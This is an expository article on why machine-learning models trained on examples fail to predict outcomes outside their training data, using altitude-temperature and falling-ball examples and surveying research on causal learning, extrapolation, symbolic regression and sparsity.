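# Learning a joint distribution and learning a law: why machine-learning models miss outcomes absent from their training data

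## What a model learns from examples, and what a law adds

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program fits a function to examples. Each example pairs a description of a case with its outcome, such as the pixels of a photograph with the word "cow", the altitude of a town with its average temperature, or the structure of a molecule with a measurement of how tightly it binds to a protein. The quantities in the description are called attributes, and the outcome is called the label. The trained program, called a model, predicts the label of a new case from its attributes. Image recognition and drug screening both use this procedure. A language model learns in much the same way, with the preceding text as attributes and the next word as the label.

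A trained model can succeed on new cases in two senses. In joint-distribution generalisation, it predicts well for cases of the sort its examples came from, such as one more Swiss town after a thousand Swiss towns. A good record of how attributes and labels occur together is enough for this. In deeper generalisation, the model may also predict well under conditions that the examples never covered, because the fitted function matches a relation that holds there too. Such a relation is a law. For example, a tide table for Brest gives next week's high water at Brest, while Newton's law of gravity explains the tides and also applies to comets. A system's regimes are the ranges of conditions in which it behaves in one characteristic way, and a law holds across regimes.

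Both names are descriptive, and neither is standard. The established terms overlap with them and with each other, but aren't exact equivalents. Learning theorists usually say "statistical generalisation" for success on new cases from the same source. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2024) uses "strong or out-of-distribution generalization" for the ability to do well in new environments, and contrasts generalising from one observation to the next with generalising from one problem to another. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) is the wider term, because it also covers test data that contain the same cases in different proportions. Some writers on AI risk distinguish deep from shallow knowledge. For them, deep knowledge is a compressed causal explanation that rules out whole families of hypotheses in advance, as the conservation of energy rules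 out every perpetual-motion machine. Shallow knowledge is a pattern found in the cases.

### Pairs, loss and the joint distribution

The standard account of learning from examples, which Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, set out compactly, starts with pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$, where $x$ stands for the attributes and $y$ for the label. All pairs come independently from one unknown probability distribution $P(x,y)$, the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of attributes and label. It splits into two factors:

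$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how common each description is, and $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely each label is given the description. The support of the distribution is the set of cases it can produce. For Swiss towns and weather stations, the support starts at an altitude of about 200 metres, because the lowest point in Switzerland is the shore of Lake Maggiore, at 193 metres.

A loss function $c(y,f(x))$ measures how wrong a single prediction is. For a category it can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for a number it is often the squared difference. The goal is a function $f$ with a small expected loss, or risk:

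$$R[f]=\int c(y,f(x))\,dP(x,y)$$

Nobody can compute this integral, because $P$ is unknown. Training therefore minimises the average loss over the available pairs. A flexible enough model can push that average to zero by memorising the pairs, so practitioners set some aside as a test set and measure the loss on those. The test pairs also come from $P$, so their average loss is a fair estimate of the risk.

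One of the theorems behind this practice bounds the gap between risk and training loss by a term that shrinks as the number of pairs grows relative to the capacity of the class of functions being considered. A common measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three suitably placed points but never for four, so their VC dimension is three. A class rich enough to map people's names to their telephone numbers has so much capacity that the bound is useless, which seems right because there is nothing to learn beyond the list itself.

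But the theorem's guarantee covers only cases drawn independently from $P$. When a problem breaks this assumption, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write, "all bets are off". Their example is a vision system that recognises cows with high accuracy but may fail on a cow standing on a beach. Such a failure would not contradict the theorem.

### Loss does not fix predictions outside the support

The gap in the guarantee is easy to state exactly. Suppose that training on Swiss towns has produced the function $f(x)=13-6x$, with $x$ the altitude in kilometres and $f(x)$ the average annual temperature in degrees Celsius. (The numbers are a rough illustration.) Now define another function $g$ that equals $f$ at every altitude in the Swiss support, and returns 40 degrees for every altitude below it. Write $S$ for the support. The difference in expected loss is

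$$R[g]-R[f]=\int_{S}\big[c(y,g(x))-c(y,f(x))\big]dP+\int_{\text{outside }S}\big[c(y,g(x))-c(y,f(x))\big]dP$$

The integral over $S$ is zero because the two functions agree there, and the integral outside $S$ is zero because $P$ puts no probability there. The functions also agree on the input of every pair in the training and held-out sets, so they get identical scores on both. Adding a million more Swiss towns would not change this, even though at sea level one function gives 13 degrees and the other gives 40.

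Training still returns only one of the two functions, and which one depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning method prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well. A method restricted to straight lines, for example, can never return $g$. In a neural network, the bias comes from the architecture, the starting values of the parameters, the path the optimiser takes and any penalties on large parameters. Long before computers, as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen recount, Leibniz pointed out that some equation passes through any set of ink spots shaken from a pen, and that people would call it a law of nature only if it were simple. Solomonoff induction is one formal version of this preference for simplicity. It is an idealised predictor that considers every program compatible with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can run it in full, but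 it does not require past and future cases to share a distribution, so the forum post *From SLT to AIT* tries to describe neural networks as a bounded approximation to it.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested the argument on a language model. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of the form $a^n b^n$. These strings follow two rules, that the numbers of a's and b's are equal and that no a comes after a b. They then gave the model openings such as "abaa", which break the ordering rule and so have probability zero in training, and checked whether its completions still made the counts match. They did in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, against zero for the network before training. Two further models were trained with an extra term, one using helpful data and the other poisoned data. All three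 models reached the same minimal test loss, but their success on the impossible openings varied widely.

The two extra models show that the alternatives to the ordinary model are actual networks, and that a test score cannot distinguish them. They do not show that ordinary training would produce such different models, because they were given information about the impossible openings. The 43.7% shows that the transformer's own bias takes it about halfway to the counting rule. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways and therefore generalise differently, so standard testing cannot by itself assure the safety of a widely deployed system.

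The argument changes little if every case has some tiny probability, as may be true of real distributions, and the integral outside $S$ is therefore not exactly zero. If the odd region has probability one in a million and the loss never exceeds 1, the two risks differ by at most one in a million, and a held-out set of 10,000 cases has a 99% chance of containing nothing from the region. Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given a model with that ability, they construct another that is arbitrarily close to it in distribution but lacks the ability.

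Learning methods search only a restricted class of functions. If the true function belongs to a narrow class, its values inside the support of the training data can determine its values outside, as two points determine a line. *Into the danger zone* (2026) works out when this holds for smooth functions of very many variables. It finds that stable extrapolation is possible but can be less accurate than approximation within the sampled range. In one dimension, the error inside that range can shrink exponentially as the approximation is refined, while the error of a stable extension beyond it shrinks only at a power-law rate. With infinitely many variables, the rate is a power law even inside the range, so extrapolation loses less accuracy by comparison. However, the main result requires an inductive bias in the form of parameters, supplied in advance, that describe how strongly the function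 depends on each variable.

### Altitude and temperature

Research on causality suggests one kind of bias that would favour a law. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) asked how a learner could find out which of two quantities causes the other. A 2020 summary under the same title describes a toy problem in which a model learns to predict temperature from altitude using Swiss data. Ideally, the model should also be right about the Netherlands, where elevations are lower than any in its data.

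Write $a$ for altitude and $t$ for temperature. Their joint distribution factorises in two ways:

$$P(a,t)=P(a)\,P(t\mid a)=P(t)\,P(a\mid t)$$

The joint distribution of altitude $a$ and temperature $t$ can be written exactly as $P(a)P(t\mid a)$ or as $P(t)P(a\mid t)$. Models built on either factorization can describe the Swiss data equally well, and Bengio and colleagues show that in general two such models score the same on a test set from the training distribution. Only the first follows the mechanism, because a thermometer's reading drops when it is carried up a mountain, while heating a town doesn't change its altitude.

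The difference appears when the country changes. In the Netherlands nearly all the land lies below 200 metres, so $P(a)$ is completely different. The physics that makes higher air colder is the same, so $P(t\mid a)$ carries over. By Bayes' rule, though,

$$P(a\mid t)=\frac{P(t\mid a)\,P(a)}{P(t)}$$

and this expression contains $P(a)$. It changes whenever the mix of altitudes changes. An annual average of 10 degrees points to a town at around 500 metres in Switzerland and to one near sea level in the Netherlands. A model that stored $P(a\mid t)$ has stored a fact about Swiss geography mixed up with a fact about air.

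Bengio and colleagues measured the advantage on artificial data, with a cause and an effect that could each take ten values. After training, they changed the frequencies of the cause and let both models adapt. The causal model had to re-estimate only the ten frequencies of the cause, which have 9 free parameters, while the reversed model had to re-estimate all 99 of its parameters. Over 10,000 runs, the causal model adapted faster. The gap was largest in the first 10 to 20 new examples and disappeared after enough data.

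That experiment supports a narrower claim than the Dutch example suggests, because it changed only the frequencies of the cause's ten values and tested no values outside the training support. For the Netherlands, a model also needs a version of $P(t\mid a)$ that remains correct below 200 metres. A table with one row for each band of Swiss altitudes has the right factorisation but no row for Amsterdam's altitude.

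The line $13-6x$ gives 13 degrees at sea level, but the Dutch average is nearer 10 or 11, in large part because the Netherlands lies about five degrees of latitude further north than Switzerland. Temperature depends on latitude as well as altitude, but latitude hardly varies within Switzerland, so Swiss data contain almost no trace of its effect. In their example with altitude and temperature, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen compare Austria with Switzerland. These neighbours are at about the same latitude and have largely overlapping altitudes, which makes it much more plausible that $P(t\mid a)$ is the same in both.

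Knowing the mechanism matters most when somebody intervenes. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a toy example with two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a common cause with it. The two genes are equally useful for predicting the trait in undisturbed organisms. But switching off gene A reduces the trait, while switching off gene B leaves it unchanged. Measuring the correlations without intervening could not have shown which gene causes the trait.

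### Three ways for an outcome to be missing

Dutch towns are absent from Swiss data because one attribute takes values beyond the range seen in training. Training data can also lack a combination of familiar values, or lack an outcome entirely. These two kinds of absence matter just as much, and models fail on them for different reasons.

#### An unseen recombination

The cow on the beach is a new combination of things that appeared in training, but never together. Whether a model can get such a case right depends on whether the attributes act separately. For example, medical records might cover patients who took either of two drugs but never both. The records are enough to predict the effect of the combination if the drugs' effects simply add up. But if the drugs interact, taking both can be lethal even though each is harmless alone, and no one could tell from the records whether they interact.

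Guo and colleagues study a stricter version, in which the attributes never all appear in the same dataset. One laboratory records lifestyle, blood tests and disease. Another records blood tests and genomes but not disease, which it wants to predict. Because both record blood tests, the first laboratory's predictions averaged over lifestyles must agree with the second's averaged over genomes for any given blood result. They prove that this condition does not determine the predictor, since for any predictor that satisfies it, another exists that also satisfies it and is arbitrarily far from the original.

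Assumptions about the mechanism can supply the missing information. Suppose that disease depends on lifestyle, blood and genome through some fixed function, that the three causes are independent, and that the remaining noise is Gaussian. The unrecorded genome then adds scatter around the predictions in the first laboratory's data. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so it adds nothing to the third moment of the errors (their average cube, a measure of lopsidedness). In the worked example, this third moment equals the cube of the genome's effect multiplied by the third moment of the genome variable, which the second laboratory can measure. Researchers can therefore recover the genome's effect from the first laboratory's prediction errors, even though that laboratory never recorded the genome. The method fails if the genome variable is symmetric, and it is presented as a proof of concept, not as a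 tool for real hospitals.

#### A value beyond the seen range

In extrapolation, the attributes are familiar but one of them takes a value outside the range of the training data, such as an altitude of zero when the data stop at 200 metres. The prediction then depends on the form of the fitted function. Some model families level off beyond the data and others continue the slope, as the case of fall times shows. The prediction can be excellent if the form is right, but it can also be very wrong even when the test score is good, as it was for the function $g$.

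#### An outcome that never occurred

The hardest absence concerns the label. Many classifiers end in a softmax, a formula that turns a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ into a probability:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training usually minimises the loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of any incorrect class $k$ is $p_k$, which is always positive, and for the correct class it is $p_y-1$, which is always negative. Gradient descent moves each score against its derivative, so at every training pair it raises the score of the correct class and lowers all the others.

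Suppose a class $m$ is on the list of possible answers but has no examples. It is the incorrect class at every pair, so each pair pushes its score down. Scores share parameters inside a network, so an update for another class can still raise $z_m$ by accident, but the constant term that belongs to class $m$ alone can only fall. The push weakens as $p_m$ shrinks, and an exponential is never zero, so the probability approaches zero but never reaches it. Once the score of class $m$ is 10 below the leading score, its probability is under 0.00005. A table of frequencies immediately gives class $m$ a probability of exactly zero. Bengio and colleagues note that the maximum-likelihood estimate for a table is the relative frequency, which is zero for a class that never occurs.

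The loss does not penalize the model for assigning class $m$ zero probability, because the class really does have probability zero in the training distribution. The held-out set contains no examples of it either, so the model's certainty lowers its loss there too. Statisticians sometimes add one imaginary example to every class to avoid zeros. With 10,000 records and three classes, this gives the missing class a probability of about one in 10,000. That probability is the same for every case, so it doesn't indicate the conditions under which the outcome would happen.

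A law can supply that hint. Suppose the records list samples of water between 10 and 90 degrees at ordinary pressure, and the possible labels are solid, liquid and gas. Every sample is labelled "liquid", so a softmax classifier trained on these pairs will most likely label water at minus 20 degrees liquid too. In thermodynamics, the stable form is the one with the lowest free energy. The free-energy curves for ice and liquid water cross at zero degrees, and ice has the lower free energy below that point, so the law predicts "solid" at minus 20 without any frozen samples in the records. However, the curve for ice is based on measurements of ice made elsewhere, so part of what a law adds is information that the training pairs did not contain.

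### Whether "interpolation" means anything in high dimensions

Altitude is a single number, so it has been clear what it means for a case to lie inside or outside the data. An image has thousands of numbers, and people disagree about what it means there. The usual definition uses the convex hull of the training set, which is the smallest convex shape that contains all its points. For points on a line, the hull is the interval from the lowest to the highest. Predicting for a case inside the hull is called interpolation, and predicting for a case outside it is called extrapolation.

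*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that interpolation almost never happens under this definition. It cites a theorem that, for points spread uniformly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull as $d$ grows, unless the number of training points exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. For 100 dimensions, that is roughly eleven trillion points. Standard image datasets behave similarly. The researchers used a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of 512 internal values, then kept a random selection of them. With 10 values, 92% of the test images in CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs) lay inside the training hull, but with 30, none did. Since deployed models are still accurate, the researchers conclude that models extrapolate all the time and that the distinction is no guide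 to performance.

Earlier papers had reported much of this. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) observed that high-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near the boundary, so generalisation requires extrapolation even when training and test data share a distribution. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) found the hull test useless when there are more dimensions than samples. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) measured the effect in CIFAR-10, where the test images lie outside the hull by about 27% of its diameter. According to that paper, a classifier's boundaries between classes form inside the hull, and the extensions of those boundaries determine how it classifies images just outside.

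Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied directly in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepting the geometry but disputing the choice of coordinates. For example, a new point on a curved wire between two old ones lies outside their convex hull, which is the straight segment joining them, but it lies between them when measured along the wire. Bonnasse-Gahot took the last hidden layer of trained image classifiers, which has 128 values per image, and used a second network to compress it. Eight dimensions, sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in those dimensions most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. More accurate models needed fewer dimensions. He also found that closeness to training examples tracked accuracy better than membership in the hull did.

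Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this by showing that data on a one-dimensional curve still escape the hull when the curve bends through many dimensions. That is correct, but it reflects the surrounding space rather than the curve itself. The evidence from these image classifiers favors Bonnasse-Gahot's view, although he tested only simple networks on two small image datasets. His result also fits the description in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* of transformers as an "interpolative database", good at patterns close to the training data and poor at anything else. That description is too strong as a general claim, because a pure database would not have balanced the a's and b's in 43.7% of impossible strings.

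The altitude example suggests a better use of the word. Suppose the temperature model received a photograph of each town instead of its altitude. Practically every new photograph, Swiss or Dutch, would lie outside the hull of the training pixels, so the hull could not separate the easy predictions from the risky ones, whereas altitude or latitude could. It is therefore more useful to ask which of the quantities that drive the outcome are outside the ranges or combinations that training covered. Answering that requires some prior idea of what drives the outcome, which the pixels alone do not provide.

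## Fall times from heights never tried

Temperature depends on altitude, latitude and other factors, but a ball's fall time can be made to depend on height alone. Suppose someone drops the same ball from many heights up to 20 metres, times each fall, and trains a model on the results, with height as the attribute and fall time as the label. Predicting how long the ball would take to fall 500 metres is a clear case of extrapolation, because that height is 25 times the largest in the data.

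### Five answers for one drop

A decision tree sorts cases into bins by asking yes-or-no questions about their attributes, and predicts the average label of the training cases in each bin. Every height above the tree's highest threshold goes into the top bin, so the tree predicts about 2.0 seconds for both 500 metres and 5,000 metres.

Other models continue in a straight line from the edge of the data. Without air resistance, the ball passes the 20-metre mark at 19.8 metres per second, so each further metre adds about 0.05 seconds. At that rate, another 480 metres add 24 seconds, and the predicted time for a 500-metre fall is about 26 seconds. The line describes a ball that stops accelerating after 20 metres.

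The law of free fall in a vacuum, with $h$ for the height and $g=9.81$ metres per second squared, is

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

and gives 10.1 seconds. In air, drag grows with speed until it balances the ball's weight, and from then on the ball falls at a constant terminal speed $v$. If drag grows with the square of the speed, a ball released at rest obeys

$$h=\frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\cosh\frac{gt}{v}$$

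With a terminal speed of 30 metres per second, this gives 18.8 seconds. Drag can also be proportional to the speed itself, as it is for very slow or very small objects. That law, adjusted to give the same time at 20 metres, gives 12.2 seconds.

| Rule | Fall from 20 m | Fall from 500 m |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Straight line from the slope at 20 m | 2.02 s | 26 s |
| Vacuum law | 2.02 s | 10.1 s |
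| Drag proportional to speed | 2.09 s | 12.2 s |
| Drag proportional to speed squared | 2.09 s | 18.8 s |

The vacuum law and the squared-drag law give fall times that differ by 0.07 seconds at 20 metres and by only 0.01 seconds at 5 metres, which a hand-held stopwatch can't reliably detect. Video may also miss the difference. *Discovery of Physics from Data* (de Silva, Higdon and colleagues, 2019) describes balls filmed falling from a bridge at 15 frames per second, or one frame every 0.067 seconds. Someone with timings this coarse could reasonably choose the vacuum law because it is short, exact and famous, but extrapolating it to 500 metres would give a fall time that is wrong by almost nine seconds.

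This is a milder problem than the one with the two temperature functions, which no amount of Swiss data could separate. The vacuum and drag laws predict slightly different fall times at every height, so better timing or many repeated drops would eventually distinguish them. Measuring the ball's speed at the bottom would also help. For a 20-metre drop, that speed is 19.8 metres per second without air and 17.8 with it, a gap of 10%, while the gap in fall time is under 4%.

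But extrapolation magnifies any remaining error. Suppose the squared-drag form is right and the experimenter estimates the terminal speed $v$ from the fall time at 20 metres. If that time is off by up to 0.02 seconds in either direction, the estimated speed could be anywhere from 27 to 35 metres per second, and the predicted fall time from 500 metres anywhere from 17 to 21 seconds. Choosing the wrong form of drag can cause a larger error. The two drag laws in the table give times that differ by at most about 0.01 seconds below 20 metres, but by more than six seconds at 500.

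Even the squared-drag law assumes that the drag coefficient, a measure of how strongly air resists a given shape, stays constant. De Silva and colleagues explain that a sphere's coefficient varies with its speed and drops steeply once the layer of air next to its surface becomes turbulent. A ball that crossed that point during a long fall would be subject to less drag than one would predict from its slower drops.

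### Why many networks continue in a straight line

One very common kind of neural network tends to give the straight-line answer. Its units use the ReLU function, which returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network therefore computes a function made of linear pieces, which must eventually become linear, though possibly only very far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked how soon this happens in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*.

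Their theorem concerns a network with two layers, trained on squared loss in an idealised setting called the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide and learns by infinitely small steps. Take any direction $\mathbf{u}$ from the origin, go a distance $s$ along it, and measure the slope of the trained function $f$ over a further step $a$. There is a constant $\beta$ for that direction such that

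$$\left|\frac{f\big((s+a)\mathbf{u}\big)-f(s\mathbf{u})}{a}-\beta\right|<\epsilon$$

once $s$ is of order $1/\epsilon$. The slope therefore settles at a rate of about one over the distance. Real networks of various widths and depths settled faster than that might suggest. A straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their predictions outside the training range. They failed on quadratic functions, cosines and sums of square roots, and the vacuum law is a square root.

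A ReLU network trained on vacuum times up to 20 metres should therefore predict about 26 seconds. If the training times come from the squared-drag law instead, the slope at 20 metres is slightly steeper and the prediction is about 29 seconds. A straight line is the right shape in that case, because a ball at terminal speed takes 1/30 of a second to fall each metre, so the true curve is almost straight at large heights. But the network's slope is wrong because it learned the slope from a ball that was still accelerating, while most of the longer fall happens near terminal speed.

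Xu and colleagues also prove that if the true function is linear, the same idealised network recovers it everywhere, provided there are enough training data and they surround the origin in all directions. In their experiments, the errors were much larger when some attributes were always positive or one was fixed. They suggest this is one reason spurious correlations do harm, as when every camel in a set of photographs stands in a desert.

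One fix is therefore to build the curved part of the problem into the network or its inputs, so that the network only has to learn a linear function. The shortest route to a town is the minimum over neighbouring towns of the route to the neighbour plus the last stretch of road. Networks with this minimum built in did well on unfamiliar road maps, where networks that take sums over neighbours failed. For bodies moving under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network each body's mass and relative position already combined according to the inverse-square law, which improved extrapolation to new masses and distances.

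For the falling ball, the repair is to give the network $\sqrt{h}$ instead of $h$. The vacuum law, $t=0.45\sqrt{h}$, is then a straight line, and a network that continues it predicts 10.1 seconds. (The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because heights and their square roots are never negative, but the network only has to keep a slope that it has seen throughout the data.) If the times come from a ball falling in air, the same network predicts about 11 seconds, but the right answer is 18.8. The repair works when the engineer already knows the right law. The same is true of the gravity experiment, where the rewritten inputs added Newton's formula but no new measurements.

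The forum post *The Extrapolation Problem* makes the much stronger claim that networks built by today's methods cannot extrapolate at all, and that more data merely widens the region in which they interpolate. One reply objected that a large enough network can approximate any function. Another commenter pointed out that the theorems behind this objection cover only bounded regions and guarantee nothing outside them. That seems right, but the post still overstates the problem, since networks do extrapolate linear functions and functions that a suitable choice of inputs makes linear. A further reply suggested that pretraining on large amounts of data can supply good assumptions about new problems. A current language model will produce $\sqrt{2h/g}$ when asked about a falling ball, but it does so because the formula appears many times in its training text, not because it inferred the formula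 from the timings up to 20 metres.

### Searching for the formula

If success depends on having the right operations, one approach is symbolic regression, which gives the learner a set of operations and has it search for a formula. Some researchers instead train an ordinary network first and then extract a formula from it, as in the case of planetary orbits.

Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, built the search into the network. The units of their equation learner compute sines, cosines, sigmoids (S-shaped curves) and products of two numbers, or pass their input through unchanged. Training starts with no restriction, then adds a penalty that drives most connections to zero, and finally removes the penalty and readjusts the surviving connections. The remaining network can be written as a short formula. Because error on held-out data would only have measured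 interpolation, Martius and Lampert ranked trained networks by both that error and the number of active units, reasoning that the simplest formula that fits is most likely the right one.

One test of this used a simulated pendulum, whose state is an angle and an angular speed. In training, both values ran from −2 to 2, and in the far test they ran up to 4 in either direction. An ordinary network had a typical error of 0.014 within the training range and 0.364 in the far test. The equation learner's errors were 0.010 and 0.016, because it had found the sine in the pendulum's equation of motion. The training angles covered more than half a period of that sine, whereas a ball's first 20 metres of fall cover far less of the curve that determines fall times from 500 metres.

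The search can also settle on a wrong formula that fits. One of the artificial test functions was

$$y=\tfrac13\big((1+x_2)\sin(\pi x_1)+x_2x_3x_4\big)$$

In nine runs out of ten, the learner found a different expression that matched the data just as well. Its average error in the far test was 0.35, hardly better than the ordinary network's 0.40. When Martius and Lampert removed the cosine from the available functions, the learner found the correct formula every time and the error fell to 0.011. With another function, the preference for simplicity led to the wrong formula, which had five active units where the true one needs at least six. That formula also did well in the far test because it is a good approximation over the tested range.

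The method helps little if the true law needs an operation that it doesn't include. The equations for a pendulum hanging from a moving cart contain a division, which the equation learner lacked. Far outside the training range, its error was 0.180, against 0.195 for the ordinary network, and just outside the range it did worse than that network, at 0.062 against 0.018.

The menu also lacks square roots and logarithms, because these are undefined for some inputs. The vacuum law $t=\sqrt{2h/g}$ is therefore out of reach if the label is the fall time. If the experimenter swaps the two columns and asks for the height given the time, the law becomes $h=\tfrac12 g t^2$, and a single multiplication unit can express it. The squared-drag law has no exact short form on this menu in either direction. But if the data record the ball's speed $s$ and its acceleration, the same law reads

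$$\text{acceleration}=g-\frac{g}{v^2}s^2$$

which again takes one multiplication. Whether the law lies within reach depends on which quantities someone thought to record.

De Silva and colleagues used accelerations for this reason. They dropped eleven balls, twice each, from about 35 metres and analysed the data from ten. Their method, sparse regression, starts from a list of candidate terms and keeps only those with substantial coefficients. The list held all products of height and velocity up to the third power, including the squared velocity that the usual drag law needs. On noise-free simulations of free fall and of drag proportional to speed, the method recovered the equations almost perfectly. When they fitted each real ball separately, most of the equations made acceleration depend on height, which has no noticeable effect on it, and two contained no drag. When they required the same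 terms for every ball, height dropped out, but drag was proportional to speed rather than to its square.

Some of the coefficients were also unphysical. With upward motion counted as positive, the equation for the baseball's first drop was

$$\text{acceleration}=-8.51+0.14\times\text{velocity}$$

The velocity of a falling ball is negative, so the second term increases the ball's downward acceleration as it falls faster. Extrapolated to a drop from 500 metres, the equation gives 8.7 seconds, which is shorter than in a vacuum. None of the balls appeared to have reached terminal speed before landing, and the researchers warn that measurements from one regime may not produce a model that works in others. They also note that Galileo did not get his law from data like these. He rolled balls down ramps, which kept speeds low and air resistance small, but choosing that method requires already suspecting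 that air matters.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Physics Learner*, tested extrapolation on the same recordings by fitting formulas for height to the first two seconds of each fall and measuring the error on the rest. Their program builds formulas step by step from a menu, explores promising branches further, and slightly favors shorter formulas. It had the lowest error for 9 of the 11 balls. The researchers included logarithms and $\cosh$ in the menu with the physics of drag in mind.

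More surprisingly, a plain cubic polynomial, which has no physical justification, had a lower error than the textbook drag law for 8 of the 11 balls. This may be because the cubic could adjust for a push from the hand or a late start in the video, while the textbook formula in this comparison assumed that each ball was at rest exactly when the clock started. The test was also short. A fall of 35 metres takes 2.7 seconds without air, so for the heavier balls the test reached less than a second past the training data. At longer times the cubic must fail for any ball that nears terminal speed, because a cubic never settles into constant speed. Its error was already 17.3 for one of the light, perforated balls, against 2.6 for the drag law.

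### Do networks lack variety?

In the short workshop paper *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) look for the general property that separates neural networks from physical laws. They call it structural variability. They classify functions by the differential equations they satisfy, which relate a function to its own rates of change. Sines, exponentials, polynomials and neural networks with smooth units all satisfy such equations. The classification takes into account an equation's order and algebraic type. Order matters because, for example, an equation that involves only the first rate of change cannot produce an oscillation. A sine and a cosine obey the same equation, so having both adds no variety. Dakhmouche and Gorji also measure simplicity by the number of bits needed to write the equation down.

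It reports that, unlike ReLU networks, networks with sigmoid or tanh units (both S-shaped) have outputs that approach a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training data. For the falling ball, such a network's predicted time rises for a while beyond 20 metres, then levels off and behaves like the decision tree's. The height at which it levels off depends on the network's trained parameters, and the formal result doesn't show that this height is near the edge of the data.

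According to the central proposition, a model whose building blocks lack variability will be arbitrarily far from some smooth function that fits the data. Dakhmouche and Gorji prove this only for building blocks that all satisfy one linear equation with constant coefficients, and only on a closed interval that contains the training points, so the result does not cover what happens beyond the data. They also make a slip in the printed proof, where they shift a function by a tiny amount at each data point and then treat it as fitting the data, however far off it was. Adding a large multiple of a function that is zero at every data point repairs the proof, so the proposition still holds.

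The falling ball shows why the property can't be the whole explanation. The family of parabolas $h=a+bt+ct^2$ lacks variability by this definition, because every member satisfies $h'''=0$ (its acceleration never changes). Yet it extrapolates perfectly to 500 or 5,000 metres when fitted to clean data from a vacuum, and fails when fitted to data from a ball in air. Extrapolation depends on whether the family contains the law at work, and a more varied family is only more likely to contain it. The paper's measure of simplicity doesn't settle the choice either. The vacuum law, $h''=g$, needs fewer bits than the law with squared drag, which has an extra term. With coarse timing, choosing the law with fewer bits gives the wrong law for a ball in air.

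To test the idea, Dakhmouche and Gorji combined sigmoid networks of different depths into one model and compared it with a standard network. The average squared error outside the training range fell from 1.17 to 0.08 for a sine and from 0.22 to 0.15 for a quadratic, but rose from 0.002 to 0.008 for a tanh curve. On electricity data, the combined model had a clear advantage in the shortest forecast window (11.5 against 15.0) but almost none in the longest (12.0 against 12.2). The paper shows that a sum of sigmoid networks must eventually flatten out, so the improvement on the sine can't last far from the data.

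### Sparsity and the overlap condition

Besides learning how fall time varies with height, a learner must decide which attributes matter. The account that Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* is strongest on this second problem. They assume that the world comes divided into distinct features and that a good learner prefers sparse hypotheses, meaning those that depend on as few features as possible.

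Aaronson and colleagues motivate their results with a riddle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Call something "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald seen so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green". Goodman argued that neither description is simpler in itself, because people who grew up with "grue" would find "green" contrived. For Aaronson and colleagues, the difference is that the green hypothesis uses one feature, the kind of stone, while the grue hypothesis also uses the date. This answers Goodman only if kind and date are the right features to start from, which they assume. They also extend the results to rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of features, so the original choice of features matters less.

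The theorem deals with yes-or-no labels. Suppose that the truth depends on at most $k$ of $n$ features, and that the learner considers only rules that do so too. Let $A$ be the set of features used by the truth or by the learned rule. If the training and test distributions agree on $A$, they can differ in any way on everything else. A weaker form requires only that they overlap on $A$. Every event in those features with probability at least $\epsilon$ in the test must have had at least $r$ times that probability in training. With $d$ for the VC dimension of rules on $k$ features, the number of examples

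$$m\ \ge\ C\,\frac{d+k\log n}{r\,\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta r\epsilon}$$

is then enough, for some constant $C$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every sparse rule that fits all the training examples has an error of at most $\epsilon$ in the test. The $k\log n$ term is the price of not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is small even for thousands of features.

The condition must cover the features used by both the true rule and the learned rule. If an irrelevant feature never varied in training, a rule that reverses its answer whenever that feature changes would still fit every example. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that such a rule will be accurate once the feature changes.

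A test on US census data suggests that sparsity also helps in practice. Aaronson and colleagues trained models on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied them to Texans. A model that used about 100 of the 711 available columns scored 87.5% on held-out Californians, and one that used about 700 scored 87.6%, so testing on Californians alone would not have revealed the difference on Texans, where the first scored 86.8% and the second 77.3%. The researchers describe this as an association, not a check of the theorem, because nobody knows which features income truly depends on, and they compared the two states only one column at a time.

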